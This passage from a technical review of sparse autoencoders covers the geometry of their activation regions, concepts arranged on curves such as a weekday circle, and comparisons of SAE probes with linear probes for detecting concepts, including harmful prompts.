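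To test whether latents can approximate an unseen concept, Zhang and colleagues left tench out of training. Combinations of latents learned from the other classes could still partly detect it. In related tests, most artificial vectors unlike the training data fell outside the chosen regions, but choosing latents to exclude more of these vectors could worsen detection of the concepts seen in training.

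In a language model, the activation regions rarely matched the intended concept. Zhang and colleagues examined 36 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, using tokens labelled by first letter. For each letter, they found the latents active on at least 70% of its tokens and chose the one with the smallest region. That region roughly matched the letter in only 5% of cases. Most regions were too wide. The one for "b" also included "getBean" and "listBox", as if the latent responded to a "b" near the start. A written rule for this latent scored 0.93 on held-out tokens, but its F1 on the whole vocabulary was only 0.55, so an easy test set can miss most of the false positives.

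Some pairs of latents together identified a more specific concept than either did alone. For example, one latent responded to forms of "add" and another to verbs for sorting. The tokens that activated both were forms of "add", "insert" and "delete", and a simple rule described them with an F1 of 0.94. Such rules fitted 31% of the overlaps well. Other overlaps had no apparent meaning, even when two latents were active together 18 times as often as expected by chance.

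### Using distances instead of directions

Hindupur and colleagues conclude that no sparsity rule suits every concept, because each rule works only if concepts have a particular shape. ReLU and JumpReLU work only if a hyperplane can separate the concepts. TopK works only if the concepts lie at different angles and vary in about the same number of dimensions, since it uses the same number of latents for every input.

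The test of the last requirement used five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, which varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions respectively. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the number of dimensions in which the cluster varied. The other rules used more latents for the more complex clusters and mostly avoided this problem.

As an alternative, they designed SpaDE (Sparsemax Distance Encoder), which replaces dot products with distances. Each latent has a *prototype* wᵢ, a point in the activation space, and the code is

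f = sparsemax(−λ‖x − w₁‖², −λ‖x − w₂‖², …)

Sparsemax subtracts the same number from every score and sets negative results to zero, choosing that number so that the results add up to 1. Suppose λ = 1 and the squared distances to three prototypes are 0.2, 0.5 and 1.5. The scores are −0.2, −0.5 and −1.5. Subtracting −0.85 gives 0.65, 0.35 and −0.65, so the code is (0.65, 0.35, 0). If λ is 4, only the nearest prototype gets a nonzero value and the code is (1, 0, 0). Training adjusts λ. The number of active latents can vary from one input to the next.

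SpaDE is linear as long as the same latents stay active, because the ‖x‖² terms in the squared distances cancel, as they do when comparing distances to two class averages. Each latent's region is therefore made up of flat-sided pieces near its prototype, and the region can enclose a concept.

In the test with six clusters, SpaDE's best latents had an F1 of 1 for both inner and outer clusters. They also reached 1 for parts of speech in a two-layer transformer that the researchers trained on sentences from an artificial grammar. In that comparison, the researchers gave the other SAEs their best settings. On photographs, using vectors from the vision model DINOv2, SpaDE had the best single latent for all ten classes and an F1 of 1 for four of them, including tench and French horns.

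These results show that the shape of activation regions matters, but they don't show that SpaDE would work well on a large language model. The SAEs in the photograph experiment had 200 latents, fewer than the 768 entries in each of DINOv2's vectors, so they did not map the vectors into a larger space. SpaDE can also divide a concept too finely. In the six-cluster test, it split one cluster in two.

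Requiring the code to add up to 1 also has drawbacks. At least one latent is active on every input, even an unfamiliar one far from all the prototypes. Each reconstruction is a weighted average of the dictionary's vectors, plus any offset, so it must lie within their convex hull, and a latent represents a location rather than a direction with a strength.

Hindupur and colleagues tested only concepts that exclude one another, such as a tench and a French horn. But a word in a court judgment can be English, in the past tense and part of a quotation at the same time. An SAE with prototypes might need a separate location for each such combination, whereas an ordinary SAE can add three directions.

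## Concepts that form curves rather than single directions

A decision boundary suits a concept that is either present in a text or absent. Days of the week, colours and temperatures instead have a range of ordered values. Tuesday comes between Monday and Wednesday, for example, and orange between red and yellow. Language models often arrange the activation vectors for such values along a curve or a curved surface, which researchers call a *manifold*, so a single direction misses part of the concept.

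### Seven days on a circle

Suppose the seven days lie at equal steps around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78), Wednesday at (−0.22, 0.97) and so on, back round to Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). The projection of each day onto Monday's direction is its first entry:

| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 0.62 |

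If the days of the week lie in order around a circle, projecting them onto a direction that points to Monday gives Tuesday the same value as Sunday, and Wednesday the same value as Saturday. Turning the direction slightly towards Tuesday breaks the ties, but the order becomes Monday, Tuesday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Thursday, Friday. Every direction in the plane mixes days from the two sides of the circle in this way. Adding a second direction at right angles to the first fixes each day's position.

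Straight-line distance is misleading too. On a circle of radius 1, days one, two and three steps apart are 0.90, 1.80 and 2.69 apart along the circle, but 0.87, 1.56 and 1.95 apart in a straight line. The third step therefore adds less than half as much straight-line distance as the first, even though the steps along the circle are equal. The midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is 0.22 from the centre, where there are no days.

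If the days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, one steering vector cannot move every day forward by the same number of days. The vector from Monday to Wednesday moves Monday forward two days, but adding it to Thursday does not give Saturday. It gives a point 2.5 from the centre, at an angle closest to Thursday's.

A single direction can still detect one value of a concept whose values lie on a circle. A threshold of 0.8 on Monday's direction separates Monday from the other six days. Curvature can even help isolate a middle value. If cold is at (−1, 0), mild at (0, 1) and hot at (1, 0), a threshold on the second entry picks out mild. No single threshold could do that if the three lay on a straight line with mild in the middle.

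### Why such curves form

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace these shapes to how often words occur near each other. January occurs near February more often than near August, and how often any two months occur together depends roughly on the time between them, not on which months they are.

The same reasoning can be worked through for days. Make a table of how far each pair of days exceeds its chance rate of occurring together, and let c₀, c₁, c₂ and c₃ be the entries for days zero to three steps apart. Simple word-embedding models, which learn only from such pairs, take their coordinates from the table's leading *eigenvectors*, which are lists of numbers that the table merely rescales when it multiplies them. Let θ be a day's angle on the circle and α the angle between neighbouring days. Multiplying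 the table by the list of values cos θ gives, for each day,

c₀ cos θ + c₁[cos(θ + α) + cos(θ − α)] + … = (c₀ + 2c₁ cos α + 2c₂ cos 2α + 2c₃ cos 3α) cos θ

because cos(θ + α) + cos(θ − α) = 2 cos α cos θ. The values sin θ get the same factor. If this factor is among the largest, each day therefore has two coordinates proportional to cos θ and sin θ, which is a circle. Faster waves, such as cos 2θ, add ripples in further dimensions.

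Historical years don't wrap around, so the theory predicts an open curve for them. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes in word embeddings and in large language models. The month circle remained in embeddings of moderate size even when they removed every sentence that mentioned two months, because the use of many other words also depends on the time of year. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the theory to other symmetries and uses it to explain why language models place celestial objects on a sphere.

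### Finding circles with an SAE

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for such shapes in the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They expected an SAE to cover a circle with many latents whose feature directions were similar, so they grouped latents by the cosines between their feature directions. They then rebuilt activation vectors from one group at a time and plotted the results along the directions in which they varied most. In GPT-2, three groups gave circles, one each for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century. Mistral 7B had circles for days and months.

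To test whether a model uses its circle, Engels and colleagues asked questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" Mistral answered 31 of 49 correctly, and 125 of 144 similar questions about months. They trained a linear probe to read the starting day's position on the circle, changed that position to another day's, and set the rest of the activation vector to its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector with one from a question that started from that other day.

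They repeated the test in Mistral with the plane found through the SAE. At layer 8, the average score gap between the old answer and the new one was −2.01, where negative values favour the new answer, compared with −2.58 for a probe trained without the SAE. When they applied both to layer 6, the gap was −2.32 for the SAE's plane and 0.03 for the other probe, so the SAE's plane worked better than the probe outside the layer where they had found it. GPT-2 also had circles but answered only 8 of the 49 day questions, so a model can have a circle without being able to calculate with it.

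### Capturing a curve or tiling it

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, ask how individual latents divide such a curve between them. They collected activation vectors from layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B for prompts that differed mainly in one quantity, such as a person's age or the temperature outside. Most sets of vectors formed curves, but those for colours formed a bowl-shaped surface organised by hue and lightness. When they moved a vector in small steps from the average for one temperature range to the average for the next, the probabilities of words such as "cold", "warm" and "hot" changed smoothly.

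Their model of an activation vector is a sum of a few points,

x = m₁ + m₂ + m₃ + …

where each m lies on the manifold of a different concept. If a manifold is just a ray from the origin, its point is a strength times a direction, as in the linear representation hypothesis. A curve usually needs more directions than it has coordinates. An angle is enough to locate a point on a circle, but the circle occupies two dimensions, and a helix occupies three.

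Bhalla and colleagues say that an SAE *captures* a manifold if one small group of latents, no larger than this number of dimensions, reconstructs every point on it. The alternative is *tiling*, in which different latents cover different stretches of the curve. Tiling has two forms:

| | Latents used for the whole curve | Which latents are active together |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | About one per dimension | The whole group, everywhere on the curve |
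| Tiling by *shattering* | Many more | Hardly any, since each has its own stretch |
| Tiling by *dilution* | Many more | Overlapping subgroups that change along the curve |

An L1 sparsity penalty encourages an SAE to tile a curve with many latents, because the penalty keeps falling as latents are added, though by less each time. On a circle of radius 1, reconstructing a point midway between two latents separated by an angle δ requires each latent to have the value 1/(2 cos(δ/2)), so their sum is 1/cos(δ/2). This sum is 1.41 with 4 evenly spaced latents, 1.08 with 8 and 1.01 with 24.

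In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) observed this effect in small SAEs trained on a circle. They were concerned that an SAE might use its latents to tile common curves and never learn rarer concepts. In one simulation with a single such curve, an SAE with 100 million latents learned only 3 million concepts.

But tiling stopped early when the artificial vectors also varied in length, as activation vectors do. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs then used only about two latents per dimension, probably one for each sign. This may be because a latent with a fixed threshold can't select the same narrow range of angles at every length. For example, a threshold of 0.9 selects points within 26° of the encoder direction on a circle of radius 1, points within 63° on a circle of radius 2, and no points on a circle of radius 0.5.

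### When a fixed group is enough

Bhalla and colleagues prove that an SAE can capture a manifold lying in a flat space of k dimensions under three conditions. The dictionary must contain k feature directions that together span exactly that space. The cosine between any two directions in the dictionary must be below 1/(2k − 1) in absolute value, which is 0.33 for a circle (k = 2) and 0.2 for a helix (k = 3). The SAE must also reconstruct the manifold accurately. The k latents can then reconstruct the manifold by themselves, with an error at most a constant multiple of the SAE's.

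The theorem assumes that the dictionary already contains the right group, so it doesn't show that training will find one. Its limit on cosines is also strict. The pair of latents that Mayne and colleagues found, with a cosine of −0.82, would violate it for any curve.

The proof also replaces the SAE's encoder with an iterative method, which avoids the amortisation gap and can use negative amounts of a direction. An SAE's latents cannot be negative, so a circle centred on the origin needs at least three feature directions in its plane. Any three directions in a plane include two with a cosine of at least 0.5 in absolute value, above the limit of 0.33. An SAE can therefore meet the conditions only if the circle is to one side of the origin, so that every point on it is a positive combination of two directions.

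To see what SAE training does, Bhalla and colleagues built artificial activation vectors in 128 dimensions. They used 48 shapes of eight kinds, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips, and formed each vector by adding points from four of the shapes. They then trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents, allowing between 3 and 25 to be active. For each shape, they selected the few latents whose feature directions best matched the shape's contribution and measured how much of that contribution those latents could reconstruct.

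Capture was best with about four active latents. Unrelated shapes shared latents when fewer were active, and several latents duplicated one another when many more were. Even at the peak, capture can't have been complete, because four shapes of these kinds occupy about ten dimensions on average, and four active latents allow only one per shape. The evidence that capture gets worse below four is weak, since three was the only lower setting tested.

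### What SAEs for a language model do

Bhalla and colleagues found dilution in Llama-3.1-8B. They trained SAEs with 32,768 or 65,536 latents, using L1, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka training, and mainly analysed those that explained more than 85% of the variance. As they allowed more latents for each manifold, the reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions the manifold occupied.

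Individual latents covered limited ranges. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, an account of the same work, describes a latent labelled as cold weather and its effects that is active at one end of the temperature curve, and another for extreme heat that is active at the other end. Both labels may be right, but neither latent shows that the two belong to one scale. The ranges for days of the week also depended on the sparsity rule. TopK divided the space by angle, while the L1 penalty gave straight boundaries, as the geometry of their activation regions would suggest.

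Some apparent fragments may be useful concepts in their own right. Most of the SAEs had latents that responded to the last digit of a year, and so became active every ten years, and other latents that indicated the decade. Dividing the curve this way uses more latents than it has dimensions, but the division is hardly arbitrary, because a decade and a last digit together identify a year, and people write years the same way.

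Some evidence also counts against very fine tiling, in which latents packed tightly along a curve should have nearly identical feature directions. Michaud and colleagues found few latents with such close neighbours in Gemma Scope SAEs for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Some SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents whose nearest neighbour had a cosine similarity above 0.97, but in the one SAE they examined more closely, all of those neighbours were dead. This does not rule out dilution, which requires latents to overlap but not to be nearly identical.

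### Grouping latents that are active together

When several latents together represent a curve, researchers need to identify which ones belong together. Engels and colleagues used the cosines between feature directions, but latents that capture the same circle can be orthogonal, as can latents that cover distant parts of a circle that several latents tile. Bhalla and colleagues instead look at which latents are active on the same tokens.

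Simple counts of how often two latents are active together can mislead, because a third latent or a common topic may link them. The *Ising model*, which physicists developed to describe magnets, tries to separate direct links from indirect ones. It gives each latent a value s of 1 when active and −1 when inactive, and assigns each pattern a probability

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jₐᵦsₐsᵦ + Σ hₐsₐ)

where h accounts for how often a latent is active overall, and the coupling J measures the direct link between two latents. With only two latents and h = 0, a coupling of 1 makes them e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely to match, both active or both inactive, as to differ. A coupling of −1 reverses the odds.

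The couplings also indicate how an SAE represents a curve. They are mostly positive under capture, mostly negative under shattering and mixed under dilution. The method groups latents with strong couplings of either sign, because latents that exclude each other may cover different parts of the same curve.

In the synthetic data, the groups matched the true shapes best when about 8 to 16 latents were active. In one BatchTopK SAE for Llama-3.1-8B, the method found groups for temperature, colours and political bias. It also found an unexpected one for uncertainty in scientific writing, such as the size of a measurement error.

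A much smaller comparison covered five ways to measure links between latents. It used three latents each for colours, days and temperature, which Bhalla and colleagues had picked using labelled examples. Ising couplings separated the three concepts well, as did the simple probability that one latent is active when another is, but cosines did not. The comparison therefore gives little reason to prefer the more complicated Ising model. Cosines had also been good enough to find the circles in GPT-2 and Mistral.

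Bhalla and colleagues call their method a workaround because latents that respond to several things blur the groups, and dilution produces the least distinct groups. The alternative is to learn groups of directions from the start. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) does this for vision models, using networks that turn blocks of directions on or off. These networks represented activations more compactly than methods based on single directions, and most of the concepts they found had two to four dimensions.

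### Do curves explain unstable dictionaries and weak steering?

Bhalla and colleagues argue that curves explain two known problems with SAEs. Two training runs could place their latents at different points along the same curve, and steering with one latent would push the activation vector off the curve instead of along it. Both effects are geometrically possible, but the experiments don't show how much of either problem they cause.

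The most relevant evidence on instability is a comparison between different kinds of SAE for Llama-3.1-8B. Their feature directions matched poorly, but their codes for points on a known manifold agreed closely in how they arranged those points. We would expect this if the SAEs had tiled the same curves differently, but we would also expect it from any SAEs that reconstruct those points well, whatever their latents mean. Instability also occurs when only the random seed changes, which this comparison did not test. Curves probably don't explain every unstable latent, since many respond to word fragments or punctuation.

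Bhalla and colleagues steered along several manifolds using averages from labelled examples, but did not report steering with single latents on the same manifolds, so their experiments do not test the claim. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) comes closer, with a curve of activation vectors for a quantity between 300 and 700. Steering in a straight line from one average to another pushed the model's predictions far outside the target distributions, while following the curve kept them much closer. This shows that steering in a straight line can fail on a curve, but the line followed the difference between two averages, not an SAE latent's direction.

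Some steering failures can be explained without curves, because some latents, such as the one for "primary", mainly detect a word the model has just read.

### Why single directions may still be enough

Many behaviours that researchers want to control seem to have a single direction. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) cites earlier studies that found one for truthfulness and one for refusal. Engels and colleagues found few interpretable circles among 1,000 groups of GPT-2 latents. They could not tell whether such features are rare, have more than two dimensions, or are present but missed by their method.

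A circle can also consist of ordinary single directions. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained a small network to compress records of which of 10,000 common words appeared in each Wikipedia passage. Each month was a separate yes-or-no input, but the network arranged the twelve month directions in a circle. Months that often appear together got similar directions, which let the network use one month to help reconstruct another. Christmas lay near December for the same reason. When the network was given more dimensions, the month directions became orthogonal and the circle disappeared.

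Prieto and colleagues distinguish such *presence-coding* features from *value-coding* ones, where a network represents a quantity because its task requires calculating with it. They trained another network to predict where one US city lies relative to another, using data in which no cities tended to appear together. The network still learned a map, and a linear probe could read a city's coordinates from its vector. A circle may therefore be an arrangement of separate concepts if it follows from which words occur together, but if it appears without such correlations, the network probably represents a quantity.

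Both explanations can apply to the same circle. The weekday circle may come from word statistics, but Mistral also uses positions on it to calculate dates. Studying how Mistral adds two days requires the plane containing the circle, though a single direction is enough to detect whether a text mentions Monday.

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) make the strongest case for single directions. They assume that activation vectors are sparse sums of fixed directions, and prove that a larger SAE with suitable sparsity should keep the most common directions and add rarer ones. General latents lost to feature splitting should eventually return in still larger SAEs.

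They tested these predictions on two models that turn whole texts into vectors, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. In SAEs with around 4,000 latents, about 70% of the latents had a match in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different kinds of text shared 26–59% of their latents. Some general latents disappeared and returned, as predicted.

These results suggest that dictionaries are more stable than earlier work implied, at least for vectors of whole texts, but they don't rule out concepts that form curves. If the days of the week form seven tight clusters around a circle, every large enough SAE might learn the same seven latents. Each latent would match across SAEs and detect its day well, without showing that Sunday is next to Monday.

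## How well single features and SAE probes detect concepts

The simplest way to detect a concept with an SAE is to pick one latent and set a threshold on its value. Another is to train a linear classifier, called an *SAE probe*, on a subset of the latents, such as 16 or 128, or on all of them. The main alternative to an SAE probe is a linear probe on the raw activation vector, which needs the same labelled examples but no SAE.

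On a single token, the encoder's linear step cannot give an SAE probe any boundary that a linear probe lacks. The pre-activations are z = Wx + b, so a classifier with weights u and bias c computes

u · z + c = (Wᵀu) · x + (u · b + c)

which is a linear probe with weights Wᵀu. The sparsity rule makes the classifier nonlinear, so several latents together can isolate a concept that no hyperplane can. It also discards information.

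An SAE probe might need fewer examples, though. A linear probe on Gemma 2 9B has to learn 3,584 weights, while a classifier on 16 latents has to learn only 16. But the labels are also used to choose those 16 latents, and that choice can be wrong. Suppose five examples have the concept, five don't, and 16,000 latents have independent random values. Each latent has a 2/252 chance of separating the two groups perfectly, so about 127 would do so despite being unrelated to the concept.

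### A comparison on 113 tasks

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE probes with ordinary methods on 113 yes-or-no tasks, including recognising front-page headlines, basketball players and grammatical sentences. The main experiments used Gemma Scope SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, and only the last token of each text.

To build an SAE probe, they ranked latents by how much their average values differed between the two classes, kept the top 16 or 128, and trained a logistic regression on those. They used SAEs with about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million latents, each with the highest L0 available. In preliminary tests, a higher L0 had given better probes, while width had made little difference. They compared the SAE probes with logistic regression on the raw vector, logistic regression on a compressed version of the vector, a nearest-neighbour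 method, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

With so many SAE probes, one of them is likely to beat the baseline on a given test set by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues guarded against this with a test they call the "quiver of arrows". For each task, they chose the method with the highest AUC on validation data and recorded its AUC on separate test data. They did this once with only the ordinary methods and once with the SAE probes added. If the best ordinary method scores 0.90 on validation data and 0.89 on test data, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 and 0.87, then adding the SAE probe lowers the recorded AUC by 0.02, because the probe is chosen for its higher validation score.

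With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, an SAE probe scored best in validation on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. Kantamneni and colleagues least expected SAEs to help in this setting, so they also tried four harder ones.

| Condition | What they changed | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Few examples | Between 2 and 1,024 training examples | Quiver of arrows |
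| Unequal classes | Between 5% and 95% of examples positive | Quiver of arrows |
| Wrong labels | Up to half the training labels flipped at random | One SAE probe against logistic regression |
| Changed inputs | Test examples altered on eight tasks | One SAE probe against logistic regression |

The last two conditions needed a direct comparison because the validation data no longer resembled the test data. SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement in any of the four conditions. The researchers often selected them based on validation scores, on up to 40 tasks in some settings, but they did no better on the test data. With very few examples, many methods had perfect validation scores, and the researchers broke ties in favour of SAEs.

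Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that having more SAE probes to choose from also increases the chance of selecting a bad one during validation. That cannot explain the whole result, because SAE probes also scored lower on average than logistic regression in direct comparisons. Tests on Llama-3.1-8B gave no reason to prefer SAE probes either.

Better SAE designs had not clearly improved concept detection by the end of 2024. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs and found a slight upward trend that could be due to chance. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team concluded that a lower reconstruction loss may not mean an SAE is more useful for such tasks. AxBench, the source of the steering scores reported earlier, also tests concept detection. Simple methods such as the difference of means did best on that test, and SAEs were not competitive.

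### When the inputs change

A detector that relies on accidental cues may fail when those cues disappear. Researchers hoped that SAE probes would be more robust, because a probe using a few latents with clear meanings should be less likely to rely on such cues. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this by translating texts, altering names, replacing historical figures with cartoon characters, and using harder versions of two language tasks. The SAE probe often lost more accuracy than logistic regression did.

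In one task, detecting the phrase "living room", a single latent had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 after they were translated into French. When the researchers tried the phrase in 15 other languages, the latent activated most on the English version and not at all on the French one. Its description, "mentions of living rooms", was right for English but too broad.

Accidental cues caused only a small part of the drop in AUC on changed inputs. For three tasks, the researchers asked OpenAI's o1 model to rank eight latents by relevance from their descriptions, then removed the least relevant. This raised the AUC on changed inputs by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, while the third seemed to need all eight latents. The original drop was much larger, so the relevant latents must also have failed on the changed inputs.

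Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reported a similar failure in March 2025. SAE probes did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, a task that matters for safety. The test included prompts unlike those in the training data. According to *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, a set of notes on the work, these were new jailbreaks, and linear probes were nearly perfect, so SAE probes had little room to do better. The team made basic research on SAEs a lower priority, although Google released Gemma Scope 2 later that year.

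### Reading every token

Other researchers had found an advantage for SAEs, and much of the disagreement comes from how the studies combined the tokens of a text. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that SAE probes were slightly better than raw probes at recognising text about biological weapons in a synthetic dataset. Its researchers took each latent's maximum activation across the tokens (*max-pooling*) and recommended training the SAE partly on data related to the task.

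Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, found a larger benefit from SAE probes in a version of GPT-4o. They used an SAE with about 512,000 latents, trained first on general text and then on conversations, but not on data for the detection tasks. They max-pooled each latent, kept the 1,000 that differed most between the classes, and trained a logistic regression on them. This probe beat a linear probe on the last token at detecting harassment, violence and false answers to factual questions.

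The exception was film-review sentiment, where the max-pooled SAE probe did worse when there were few examples. Tillman and Mossing suspect that the last token already summarises a review's sentiment, so the other tokens mostly add noise. An SAE probe that used only the last token did better, and one that used pre-activations at that token did about as well as the linear probe. We would expect the second result, since a classifier on pre-activations at one token is itself a linear probe.

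Max-pooling helps much less with raw activation vectors than with SAE latents because it takes the maximum of each entry separately. Suppose a concept's score is the first entry minus the second. One text has tokens (3, 0) and (3, 3), which score 3 and 0, so its first token contains the concept. Another text has tokens (3, 3) and (0, 0), which both score 0. Max-pooling the entries gives (3, 3) for both texts, while max-pooling the scores gives 3 for the first text and 0 for the second. Each latent's activation is already a score along a learned direction, so its maximum can preserve a brief mention of a concept.

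Max-pooled pre-activations worked as well as max-pooled latent values, so the sparsity rule contributed little to Tillman and Mossing's result. The benefit seems to come from applying many useful encoder directions to every token.

A probe can learn to combine tokens without an SAE, however. Kantamneni and colleagues trained an *attention-pooled* probe, whose score for a text is

a₁(v · x₁) + a₂(v · x₂) + …

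Here x₁ and x₂ are the activation vectors of the first two tokens, and v serves as a linear probe's weights. The probe gives each token t a weight aₜ proportional to e^(q · xₜ), with the weights adding up to 1, and learns q and v from the labelled texts. If a text has two tokens, with v · x equal to 3 and 0 and q · x equal to 2 and 0, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12 and the text scores 2.64, compared with 1.5 for a plain average.

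The result depended heavily on the choice of baseline. On a random subset of Kantamneni and colleagues' tasks, last-token SAE probes beat last-token baselines 2.2% of the time. Max-pooled SAE probes beat the same baselines 19.6% of the time, but this fell to 8.7% when the baselines could also use attention pooling. Kantamneni and colleagues say they used 60 datasets, but the three percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46. If so, the drop from 19.6% to 8.7% is a difference of five datasets.

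| Study | Data | SAE probe reads | Baseline reads | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | One synthetic dataset | Maximum over tokens | Maximum of each raw entry | SAE slightly better |
| Kantamneni and colleagues, main test | 113 tasks | Last token | Last token | SAE no better on average |
| Kantamneni and colleagues, pooling test | Random subset | Last token or maximum | Last token or attention-pooled | SAE wins 8.7% |
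| Tillman and Mossing | Four tasks | Maximum over tokens | Last token | SAE better on three |
| Smith and colleagues | Harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts | Not compared here | Linear probe | SAE worse |

Neither Tillman and Mossing nor Gallifant and colleagues (2025) tested an attention-pooled probe, so their results do not show that an SAE is necessary. Gallifant and colleagues trained classifiers on all of an SAE's latents, recording each only as active or inactive, and these probes beat single-token baselines on safety-related data. Kantamneni and colleagues tried the same reduction on their own tasks, and it made no significant difference.

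Tillman and Mossing got the best results with few examples by adding a question to the text, such as whether it contained violence, and training a linear probe on the model's state just before it answered. With many examples, this method was about as good as the SAE probe. It also did better when they trained on English and tested on other languages, or switched between single messages and conversations. In two of these four comparisons, the SAE probe did worse on the new data than a last-token probe that had scored the same on data like the training data. But asking a question requires running the model again, while an SAE can reuse activation vectors already computed.

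SAEs may also help with messier data. In an account of its work with the Japanese company Rakuten on finding personal data, Goodfire argues that earlier tests mostly used well-defined tasks, good labels and inputs similar to the training data. This is a fair criticism of many datasets, but less so of the tests with changed inputs and wrong labels described above. Real labelling errors may still differ from random ones. For example, if annotators consistently overlook one kind of address, a classifier can learn the mistake, whereas random errors partly cancel out. Personal data can also appear anywhere in a message, so the last token is a poor place to look for it.

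### Finding concepts nobody labelled

Even if a linear probe is the better detector, someone must first decide what it should detect. An SAE can suggest concepts that nobody has thought to label, as with the latents for sarcasm and a toxic persona in GPT-4o. Earlier, Smith and Brinkmann used SAE latents to find unwanted features in a *preference model*, a model that predicts which answers people will prefer.

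Kantamneni and colleagues found a flaw in a dataset of human and ChatGPT writing by examining a single SAE latent. The latent distinguished the two kinds of text with an AUC of 0.82, but it seemed to respond mainly to punctuation, so they checked how the texts ended. ChatGPT's texts were more likely to end in a full stop, and the human ones in a space. A classifier could therefore do well without learning anything about style.

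They also found errors in CoLA, a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. One latent seemed to respond to bad grammar, and many of the sentences where its activation didn't match the label were ungrammatical. Three language models then judged 1,000 sentences, and the majority judgment differed from the label for 25% of them. That figure may be too high, since native speakers disagreed with only 13% of the labels in an earlier check.

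On the sentences with apparently wrong labels, the single latent was more accurate than a 128-latent SAE probe, which was more accurate than logistic regression. But the three were about equally accurate over all sentences, so the single latent must have made more mistakes on the correctly labelled ones. A single latent is less flexible than a full classifier, so it is less able to fit either wrong or correct labels.

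Ordinary probes could find both problems. Logistic regression flagged many of the same mislabelled sentences. When the researchers ran their probe for detecting ChatGPT's writing on 2.8 million tokens of other text, it was most active on punctuation. Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels had been more optimistic after an initial two-week project, but later added that logistic regression worked just as well even on the interpretability cases that had excited them most.

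This comparison does not fully settle whether SAEs are useful for discovery, because the researchers ran the ordinary probes after learning from the latents what to look for. A probe also gives only one direction for a task, while an SAE can reveal several separate cues. Websites such as Neuronpedia already describe many latents, which saves work.

Those descriptions can be misleading, though. One latent identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so it is a good detector with a bad label. Another latent responded to strings of numbers but distinguished headlines from Barack Obama's presidency with an AUC of 0.782, probably by relying on an accidental cue. Neither problem can be seen from the AUC alone.

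### How well random directions do

A large dictionary will contain some useful latents by chance, so a high detection score does not show that training found a model's concepts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect by training SAEs with some weights fixed at random values. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents on two layers of Gemma 2 2B. Accuracy is for a classifier that uses only the most promising latent for each concept, and guessing would give 0.50.

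| SAE | Encoder directions | Feature directions | Accuracy, layer 12 | Accuracy, layer 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | Trained | Trained | 0.721 | 0.806 |
| Frozen decoder | Trained | Random and fixed | 0.692 | 0.730 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Trained | Cosine of at least 0.8 with a random start | 0.659 | 0.758 |
| Frozen encoder | Random and fixed | Trained | 0.638 | 0.722 |

The frozen encoder is a better comparison for detection than the frozen decoder, because a latent detects a concept with its encoder direction. Korznikov and colleagues emphasise the small gap between 0.72 for the trained SAE and 0.69 for the frozen decoder, but training could still adjust the encoder in the frozen-decoder SAE. The frozen encoder's advantage over guessing was 62% as large as the trained SAE's at layer 12 and 73% as large at layer 19. Random encoder directions therefore account for much of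 the score, but not all. With five latents at layer 12, accuracy was 0.849 for the trained SAE and 0.731 for the frozen encoder.

The soft-frozen decoder is less random than it sounds, because training could move its feature directions a long way towards real concepts. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its initial direction can turn by 37°, which is enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to the initial one. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

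Random encoders detect concepts partly because the dictionary is large. Among 73,728 random directions, the best match to a given direction has a cosine of about 0.09. If activation vectors vary equally in every direction, and the ideal detector puts the averages of two equally common classes three standard deviations apart, the best random direction would put them only 0.27 standard deviations apart, for an accuracy of about 55%. The frozen encoders did better than that, perhaps because real activation vectors vary mostly along far fewer directions, which makes a good match more likely.

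Across two models and several layers, trained SAEs did significantly better than partly random ones in 21 of 30 comparisons using one latent, and reconstructed activation vectors better in all 30. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a verdict on SAEs, and suggest that new SAE designs should have to clearly beat partly random ones.

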